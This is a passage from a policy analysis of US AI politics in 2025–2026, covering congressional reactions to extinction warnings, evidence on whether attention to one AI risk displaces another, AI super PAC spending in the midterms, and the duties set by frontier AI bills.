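Most of the warnings that drew Congress's attention in September came from people inside the industry. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes his resignation as the main motive for a bipartisan bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. On 9 September OpenAI urged Congress to make national safety requirements compulsory. Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators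 inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation.

These concerned loss of control, which neither of Trump's orders had addressed. None of them was an accident or a new capability, though the Hugging Face breach in July probably helped people take them seriously.

Congressional leaders responded at once but disagreed about whether to act. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for "decisive congressional action immediately". Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium on AI development would give China the lead. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch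 that week. Thune, the Senate majority leader, was unsure whether his own bill would get "any traction".

Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by then, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. But no single bill had majority support. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, a report from NPR, found that Republicans were divided and Democrats seemed content to wait, since they expected to control at least one chamber in January. Most members left Washington that week until after the election.

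The federal result was the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September, which is much closer to Johnson's position than to Jeffries's. Extinction had become a subject at the Speaker's press conferences, but developers had no new duties under federal law.

In California, Newsom had signed two bills on outside scrutiny of AI by the week of Coxon's resignation. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate organisations that will assess risks from new frontier models by 2028, and AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by 2029. The legislature could hardly have written and passed both in a few days, so the September warnings do not explain them.

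The June testing scheme was still largely secret. LaCasse reported that the White House had outlined it to a handful of companies in August, and that more than two dozen advocates on the left and right were asking to see it. One group had sued for the document. Until the government publishes it, outsiders cannot tell how much testing the order produced.

### After the election

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) hoped that the threat of Trump's veto would keep the new Congress's AI legislation modest.

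In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues report that when AI systems malfunction, the caucus plans to use its contacts in industry and intelligence to quickly work out what happened and advise Congress. If this works, lawmakers will depend less on the developer's account of an incident.

A spy scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia then shifted lawmakers' attention to chip sales to China. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of one of Nvidia's major customers was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Several bills to restrict these sales were already pending, and lawmakers tried to attach parts of them to the annual defence bill. Both Johnson and Jeffries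 favoured adding chip restrictions. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad.

Commerce may have been preparing that rule anyway. Still, the episode fits Kingdon's account, with a scandal, finished proposals and leaders of both parties who were willing to act. In September, by contrast, warnings about human extinction had not brought Johnson and Jeffries together on anything. Chip controls affect who can build powerful models, but they do not require anyone to test whether a model is safe.

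Public discussion of AI risk had increased again by early December. The Associated Press reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to treat AI development as a national emergency and had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. A new group called Irreplaceable had begun a campaign to halt frontier development, at a cost of at least a million dollars. At a Washington panel on preemption on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, was willing to leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but objected to a three-year limit on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

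Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more hopeful about a federal law than a year earlier. She credited a more engaged public and pressure from state laws. Events may well have engaged the public, but the state laws resulted from the political fights that this view treats as secondary.

### What the earlier fights contributed

People who think conflict matters more can reasonably reply that somebody has to decide what an event means. After the espionage report, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, wrote that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority "tomorrow", according to Common Dreams. The House committee saw Chinese espionage. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher then at Meta, saw an attempt to scare politicians into rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic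 of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering a month before the report appeared, so that interpretation was already in circulation.

The political fights also supplied much of the legislation. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that preempted state laws, and Trahan wrote that Mythos motivated her to support one. But Bullock found that some of the transparency provisions in their Great American AI Act came almost word for word from California's SB 53. The kill switch that Representative Ted Lieu promoted in September likewise resembles the shutdown requirement in SB 1047.

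This reply works less well for the executive branch. The June order relied on intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, and the June licence relied on export controls, which Bullock complained were never designed for anything like frontier AI. Officials used the powers they had, and those powers suited the risk that had alarmed them. Frazier and Rozenshtein had suggested in May that the administration might be starting to take biological risks seriously too, but the order signed three weeks later does not mention biology. It selects models for testing only by their cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a virus but was poor at hacking would not be selected. SB 1047 and the federal bills that borrowed from its successors also cover biological weapons and loss of control, because their drafters had listed those dangers before any event forced them to.

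## Does attention to one AI risk come at the expense of another?

The four views disagree about whether attention to one issue reduces attention to others. People who think the fight over rules displaces the risks treat attention as limited, so that more for one issue leaves less for the rest. Critics who call catastrophe a distraction from present harms do the same. People who think conflict makes the risks better known expect someone who reads about one danger from AI to take more interest in the others.

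Whether attention to one AI risk comes at the expense of another depends on whether that attention is limited. A newspaper has one front page a day, and a committee that spends a morning on preemption cannot spend the same morning on synthetic DNA. But the newspaper can print more articles about AI over a year, and a reader who learns to fear engineered viruses can still worry about deepfakes. Even where attention is limited, the topic displaced may have nothing to do with AI. A hearing on runaway agents might replace one on broadband instead of one on hiring software.

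### What people worried about after reading headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) directly tested whether attention to one AI risk crowds out attention to another, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about harms AI causes now, such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that their tone would be consistent across groups.

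Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans that June. Nobody took part twice. Participants in Study 1 rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. Those in Study 2 rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be if they happened. Those in Study 3 rated all three.

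The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
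| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

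The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. This doesn't seem to have reduced their concern about present harms, which would show up as mostly negative values in the last seven rows. Six of those rows are positive, including the only one that clearly differs from zero.

In Study 2, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms almost half a point lower. The result only just missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance, so it is harder to dismiss than the paper's title suggests. The fall did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants and a better measure because each person rated every statement instead of one picked at random. Chance is therefore the most likely explanation, but Study 3 had no British participants, so it did not repeat the British half of the test. Hoes and Gilardi state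 in their discussion that reading about existential risk does not reduce concern about present harms. In their summary of the results, they more cautiously report no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

In Study 3, people also already thought AI was much more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and much more likely to do so, although they expected the impacts to be about equally large. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

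Reading five headlines is little exposure compared with two years of news. The rating scales also let participants raise their concern about every risk at once, whereas a legislator with one hearing to schedule has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to such a choice, but they based their test on the ratings. They did not study legislators, editors or donors. The headlines did not cover a fight over who may regulate AI, so the experiments cannot show whether news about preemption lowers concern about the risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to treat AI as human-like, accepts the result for individuals but considers the question still open for funding, expertise and the agendas of institutions.

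Longer exposure can move opinion further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and those who had known least about the subject shifted most. But the audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, and the reported shifts concern only existential risk, so they do not show whether worry about present harms rose or fell.

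### What people searched for

Warnings about extinction from AI became prominent in the spring of 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training larger models and leading researchers signed a statement that ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The timing allows a rough natural test of whether attention to one AI risk comes at the expense of another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies on Grunewald's comparison, made later that year, of searches, policies and funding before and after the warnings.

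Google searches for most of the people and organisations working on AI's present harms held steady or rose after the warnings. Searches should have fallen if the warnings had crowded out attention to those harms. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by one standard deviation, a large change relative to their usual variation.

This does not rule out crowding out, because ChatGPT had increased interest in everything to do with AI. Grunewald therefore estimated how interest in existential risk affected other searches after allowing for interest in AI generally. Most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. The warnings seemed to increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and to slow the rise in searches for "AI ethics" very slightly. The estimated negative effect on searches for "copyright" was larger, but people search for that term for many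 reasons unrelated to AI. The estimates also assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald admitted was unrealistic.

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole comparison with later figures. The closest evidence is the search data in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which run into the second half of 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the open letter, the statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. These reports of a present harm raised interest in regulating AI more than two years of warnings about extinction had.

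Polls offer little evidence on whether the warnings made people more worried about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found that concern held steady at around 60%. A blog post, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports that the Seismic Foundation, where two of those researchers work, found a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. These findings are unlikely to both be right unless they come from different questions, and neither reliably establishes a trend.

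### What the news covered

News outlets have some room to cover one AI risk more without covering another less, but that room is limited. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected English-language articles about AI published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The model's sorting agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 300.

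Economic and environmental harms were the most common category in South Africa, at 44.6% of articles, and in the United States, at 37.3%. Deliberate misuse was the most common in Britain, Australia, India and Israel. The misuse category combines cyberattacks with disinformation and targeted manipulation, so a story about a fake election video counts the same as one about an attack on a power station. About a fifth of American articles covered the failures and limitations of AI systems, the category nearest to misalignment, though it also includes ordinary unreliability.

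Within the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote more about misuse than left-leaning outlets (43.1% of articles against 36.2%) and less about economic and environmental harms (25.7% against 36.7%). They also wrote more about discrimination and toxic content (36.1% against 24.9%), but the two groups covered different kinds of bias. Right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down Black applicants and about a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a faulty facial recognition match. A law that satisfied one side would probably do little for the other. When they covered AI safety, right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control, and left-leaning outlets wrote more about weak guardrails. The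 right-leaning group is small, with fewer than 500 articles.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, by the same three researchers, covers 16,312 articles from 27 countries and treats existential risk as a separate category. Existential risk appeared in 7.2% of the articles, and in 9.1% of those from right-leaning outlets compared with 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. These figures are less reliable than those from the six-country study, because the model's coding matched that of human coders much less often.

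Neither study can show one risk pushing out another, since both pool almost three years of coverage into a single figure. But their figures do put a ceiling on how much coverage of present harms the extinction stories could have displaced. If every article that mentioned existential risk had replaced one about a present harm, present harms would have lost about one article in fourteen. Outlets at both political extremes also covered nearly every kind of risk more than neutral outlets did, which looks more like a general interest in AI's dangers than competition between them. Article counts ignore prominence, though. A front-page extinction warning counts the same as a paragraph about hiring software on page 20, so the counts could miss competition for the front page, where space is tightest.

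### Why extinction warnings have not mobilised people

The warnings may have achieved little, even if they took no attention from other risks. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three psychological tendencies kept the warnings from producing any lasting movement. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI systems rapidly improving themselves feels unrealistic. They also engage most with things they can connect to their own lives, and a lonely teenager is easier to relate to than a superintelligence.

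*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample because it changed public opinion even though nobody had lived through such a war. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities. No comparable memory exists for AI.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so a campaign about engineered viruses might reach people whom a campaign about extinction would not.

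The two results are compatible because this method forces a choice between messages, while Hoes and Gilardi used rating scales. A person can worry about extinction and still find a message about jobs more compelling. However, the test measured preferences between messages, and participants didn't have to sign or join anything. The researchers work for campaign and policy groups and wanted to know which message to use.

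They advise campaigning on jobs and children, in the hope that a public angered by everyday harms will demand rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. This hope is reasonable for audits, which can cover both kinds of harm, but weaker for pathogens, because a voter angry about chatbots has no particular reason to ask for checks on synthetic DNA. The television campaign against the Great American AI Act took much the same approach and left out frontier risks.

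Public concern about one AI risk therefore does not seem to reduce concern about another. But a campaign has only a few seconds to win someone over, and in that time frontier risks tend to lose out to present harms, which is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts.

### Committee time and laws

Legislatures have firmer limits on their attention than the public does. No published study appears to measure how many hours a legislature has spent on each AI risk, or whether more time for one meant less for another. Such a study is possible because the transcripts are public.

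Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, comes closest to measuring how attention is divided among AI risks. She examined six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recordings. She studied how witnesses, most of them from the technology industry, described AI and argued for particular kinds of regulation, not how long they spent on each danger. Extinction warnings may not have crowded out other concerns, since journalism and election deepfakes each had their own hearing when those warnings were most prominent.

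In the states, AI's risks may have competed for attention with its benefits rather than with one another. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. The reports consistently emphasised AI's benefits over its risks and often treated the risks briefly and vaguely. A report mostly about economic growth has little room for either discrimination or pathogens, regardless of how the people concerned about each view one another.

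Policymaking after the spring of 2023 also counts against a simple trade-off. President Biden's executive order in October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights that year. Swoboda and colleagues add that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in the same period that he vetoed SB 1047. One of these researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a pause, but anyone can check these examples.

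They show that present harms stayed on the agenda, but not how much more attention those harms would have received without the talk of extinction. Arvind Narayanan, who once believed the distraction argument, later wrote that he had been wrong about both public opinion and policy. In his view, the safety and ethics camps had repeatedly benefited from each other's work since the Biden order, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

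The trade-off was easier to see when an agenda had a fixed number of slots. At the 2023 British summit, three of the four round tables on risks concerned matters related to catastrophe, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness.

There is fairly good evidence that extinction warnings did not keep legislators from addressing present harms, because they passed so many laws on those harms. It is much less certain whether arguments about preemption drew attention away from frontier risks. The Great American AI Act is the best evidence that they did, but one bill is not enough to establish what Congress would otherwise have done with the time it spent on preemption.

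### Money and staff

Research budgets are fixed within a given year but can grow over time. No study seems to have tracked spending on each AI risk over time or tested whether funding for one reduced funding for another. The available figures cover only a handful of grants.

Grunewald looked at the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of groups working on AI's present harms. In 2021, Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, months after the extinction warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, received $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

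If the warnings had taken money from this work, these groups should have been among the first to suffer, and they did not. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the warnings. The figures also stop in 2023 and exclude spending inside companies, where much of the testing happens. Swoboda and colleagues mention one way the technical work could conflict. Removing biased and toxic text from training data helps with discrimination but may do nothing to stop a capable model from pursuing its own aims, so a team with the resources for only one project has to choose between the two problems.

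Trade-offs are clearest inside a single organisation, as when Britain's AI Security Institute started working on fraud and stopped working on bias. Total work on AI risks in Britain may still have grown that year, but that was little help to someone who wanted the institute to test a new model for discrimination before its release.

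## Do the fights make AI safety partisan and politicians silent?

A political fight can make a cause better known and still damage it, because people remember who was on which side. In *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, Leicht predicted such damage. Before SB 1047, he wrote, advocates could present safety rules as common sense, useful if the dangers turned out to be real and harmless otherwise. The bill united technology companies, supporters of open models and sceptical academics against it. Leicht expected them to be ready for the next proposal, so any politician who made one would have to expect a fight. He thought safety legislation would never be as easy to promote again, although he admitted that the common-sense pitch might always have been an illusion.

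He was right that the opposition would organise. In August 2025, investors and OpenAI's president launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more money than any AI safety organisation had. But he overestimated what opponents could stop. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws after the veto, though California's requires less than SB 1047 would have.

Leicht was describing rival camps, which need not match the two parties. Frontier safety would be a partisan issue if most Democrats wanted strict rules and most Republicans opposed them. If a Republican governor wants rules that a Republican president rejects, the disagreement is within the party, and the governor can still look for Democratic allies. Politicians may also say nothing because they expect any position to hurt them politically. A risk gets plenty of attention when the parties fight over it, though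 perhaps no law, and gets neither when politicians avoid it.

### What voters of each party think

Polls give little sign that voters have split by party. In November 2025 the Pew Research Center found that nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). Republicans had been more worried in Pew's earlier surveys, so the gap closed during the fights over SB 1047 and preemption. Gold also cites a September 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly. With support that high, it is unlikely that most supporters of either party were opposed.

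Neither question was about frontier risks in particular. Someone worried only about leaked medical records could agree with Gallup's, and the other was about AI in daily life rather than dangers such as a model helping to build a pathogen. The Future of Life Institute's own poll, in which most Republican voters favoured testing before release, came closer to addressing frontier risks.

Voters can also agree about a policy and disagree about whom to trust with it. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* mentions a Pew survey in which Democrats were less confident than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* reports that after the midterms David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, told a party conference that AI was a rare issue on which voters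 of both parties embrace regulation. Rob Flaherty, whose group Tomorrow Together had spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation, said voters had not known which party to trust on AI when the campaign began, and that Democrats now had the lead. Both men had an interest in making these claims, but the claims are compatible.

Voters may stop agreeing if party leaders take clear sides. In experiments that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, students judged a welfare proposal mainly by which party supposedly supported it, even when its content conflicted with their own beliefs. A similar experiment on AI rules would most directly test whether a political fight can turn voters against those rules.

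Trump gave Republicans a strong cue in September 2026, when he called the warnings about AI a hoax. About seven weeks later, two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Democrats alone could not have produced that figure, but without a breakdown by party, we can't tell how many Republicans had followed Trump.

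### Where politicians divide

Party leaders look more divided than their voters. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* put Republicans, investors and large platforms on one side, and Democrats, civil liberties groups and state regulators on the other. Johnson's and Jeffries's responses to the warnings of September 2026 fit that description well.

The main bills have sponsors from both parties, which doesn't fit the claim that the fights make AI safety partisan. Obernolte worked with Trahan, Maloy with Jacobs and Beyer, and Cruz and Thune with Klobuchar. Bannon and Sanders both opposed preemption and want strict limits on the most powerful models. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) had already described worries about AI as "without an anchor in one party".

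Republicans disagree openly about AI regulation. The White House pressed Utah legislator Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. He instead campaigned against political spending by AI groups and technology billionaires, and won his race in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has distanced himself from Trump's support for the industry. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who will succeed DeSantis, and Donalds then backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

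Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025) also found two camps among Democrats. One wanted to embrace AI to beat China and win the jobs data centres bring, and the other wanted to slow the industry. In 2025 Jeffries appointed mostly moderate, pro-business members to lead the party's House commission on AI, according to the Financial Times' *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms*. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, on the party's left, promised to take no money from AI interests and urged colleagues to do the same.

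### Who paid for the campaigns, and what the advertisements said

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders supplied all of the $25 million it raised in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the other main donor. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat who also runs ARI, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Leading the Future's rival, Public First.

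Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm but barred it from using the money to influence elections directly. The nonprofit still passed nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That money may have come from other donors, but a large gift for other purposes makes it easier for the nonprofit to spend the rest of its money on campaigns. Anthropic's condition therefore probably had less effect than it seems.

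Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats, so neither was trying to tie its cause to one party. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit, and Public First's total is the group's own count.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light federal framework in place of state rules | Stricter oversight, with states free to regulate |
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
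| Spending on Alex Bores in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Federal filings up to late October show that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

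Some of the advertisements did not mention AI. Leading the Future planned to talk about whatever moved voters, such as immigration and economic opportunity (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). One of its first advertisements described Chris Gober, a Texas lawyer running for the House, as a "Trump conservative", and its closest reference to AI was a phrase about investment in American technology. Such a campaign can change who writes AI laws without telling voters anything about AI. In late October, by contrast, Democrats spent $4 million on advertisements about AI against Republican incumbents in four competitive House seats (Curi, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, 2026).

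### The primary in New York's 12th district

The two networks spent more on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, than on any other race. The district is so safely Democratic that the primary all but decides who represents it. Jerry Nadler was retiring, and in October 2025 Alex Bores entered a crowded race to replace him. Bores, a state assemblyman who had once worked for the software company Palantir, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's frontier safety law.

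The following month Leading the Future made Bores its first target. An early advertisement claimed that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The advertisement brought the industry's case for preemption to voters in a congressional race. Josh Vlasto, one of the group's leaders, called Bores the "puppet of an extreme movement". Bores welcomed the attack, telling Semafor that his opponents sounded terrified of him.

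Public First's super PACs defended Bores. By Sledge's count the two sides spent $21.3 million on him, and NDTV Profit's figures add up to about $23 million. On 23 June 2026 he lost to Micah Lasher, another Democrat.

Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a pause in building data centres. So Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing one supporter of frontier regulation, and another won. Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

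A single race with free publicity and heavy spending on both sides cannot show whether the money spent against Bores caused his loss. Nathan Calvin of Encode said Bores had been polling in single digits before the attack, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, had expected Bores to lose simply because the field was crowded, and later described Lasher as the presumptive nominee from the start.

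The race had a clearer effect on Leading the Future itself. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not give again.

### Did the money keep candidates quiet?

Leicht argued in July 2026 that campaign money was driving politicians away from the subject of AI. He wrote that the money turned every race where it was spent into a race about AI, so congressional leaders were encouraging members to take no position and some candidates refused to engage with AI policy at all, though he named none of these leaders or candidates.

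Earlier reporting partly supports him. In April the Financial Times reported that leading Democratic consultants had advised candidates not to antagonise the industry's campaign groups, even though the party's polls showed wide support for tougher rules. People close to four campaigns confirmed this anonymously. The newspaper found that only a handful of Democrats besides Bores had put AI at the centre of their campaigns, including Scott Wiener, who was running for Congress.

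The consultants were thinking of 2024, when Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, spent roughly $130 million and helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry. Vlasto had advised Fairshake before he joined Leading the Future. Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser, told the Financial Times that candidates had little to gain by attracting $20 million in hostile spending and that it would often be "easier to say nothing".

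But many candidates did talk about AI. Two months before the consultants' warnings became public, Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) reported that a growing number of Democrats were making AI regulation central to their campaigns. By August, candidates from both parties, including the Republican nominees for senator in Michigan and governor in Pennsylvania, wanted to pause data centre construction, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

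Possible Democratic presidential candidates were much less willing to discuss losing control of AI than data centres or electricity bills. Axios asked nearly 20 of them whether they supported Sanders's call to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Only one answered directly, and about half did not respond. Several who avoided the question gave their views on data centres or electricity bills instead.

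Campaign money is a poor explanation for this. Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg were among those who did not respond, and none of them was on the ballot in 2026. They may have been thinking of donors in 2028, but Sanders's proposal was also awkward to discuss because it would halt a technology instead of testing it. The party may not have decided what it thought. When Axios asked Senator Ed Markey in May what Democrats would do differently about AI if they won Congress, he said they would hold hearings (*Democrats' AI strategy is MIA*, 2026).

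The industry's support could embarrass a candidate as well. Tech Oversight Project (2026) published a letter urging five House Democrats to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement, partly because the group wanted to override state laws that protect children and workers. In May, Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon distanced herself from the group's endorsement and then hastily reversed herself, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*. Such disputes made AI companies' influence over politicians better known, but a voter could follow them closely without hearing about any frontier risks.

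### The November results

The winning percentages of both networks are weak evidence of their influence, because a group can raise its percentage by backing people who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that in 2026 Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also gave to plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had hardly any record on AI.

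Leading the Future did badly where the outcome was in doubt. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that it and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Republicans it supported in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost. Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio after Fairshake and its allies had spent $64 million to stop him. His win should make the warning from 2024 less frightening.

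Public First helped elect Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. But Democrats won almost everywhere that night, and some of these candidates would have won or lost no matter how much anyone spent over AI. Leicht predicted early in the year that ordinary politics would obscure most of what the midterms could show about AI.

Politicians seemed less afraid afterwards. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia spoke of the risk of human extinction in his victory speech. Jacquez, who had described the chilling effect in April, now expected members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money.

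The election may still make AI safety more partisan, even if no politician has changed position. Several Republicans backed by Public First lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, although Celeste Maloy kept her seat. The best-known new supporters of frontier rules in Congress are Democrats, and Tomorrow Together is now paying for research on how Democrats should talk about AI before 2028.

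Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. Democrats will hold at least 56 seats, so even a united party would need up to four Republican votes. Leicht expected the best chance of passing a law to start soon after the midterms and end when the presidential primaries begin in earnest, around late 2027. From then on, candidates who want to campaign on AI have a reason to leave the issue unsettled until after the election.

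## Which risks reach the texts of laws and bills

Most of the main frontier AI bills cover biological misuse, cyber misuse and "loss of control", legislators' usual term for the danger from misalignment. Political advertisements about AI, by contrast, rarely mention engineered viruses or systems that escape human control. The bills differ in how much potential harm triggers a duty, what the developer must then do, and whether anyone can enforce it. But frontier bills are a small part of what governments write about AI, and the great majority of federal documents on the subject do not mention misalignment.

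### What developers must do

| Text | Main duties for developers | Legal force at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Write a safety protocol, build a full shutdown, pass yearly outside audits, report incidents, withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | None, because Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
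| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, pass yearly independent audits | Enacted, with audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Companies choose whether to sign, but the AI Act's duties bind them anyway |
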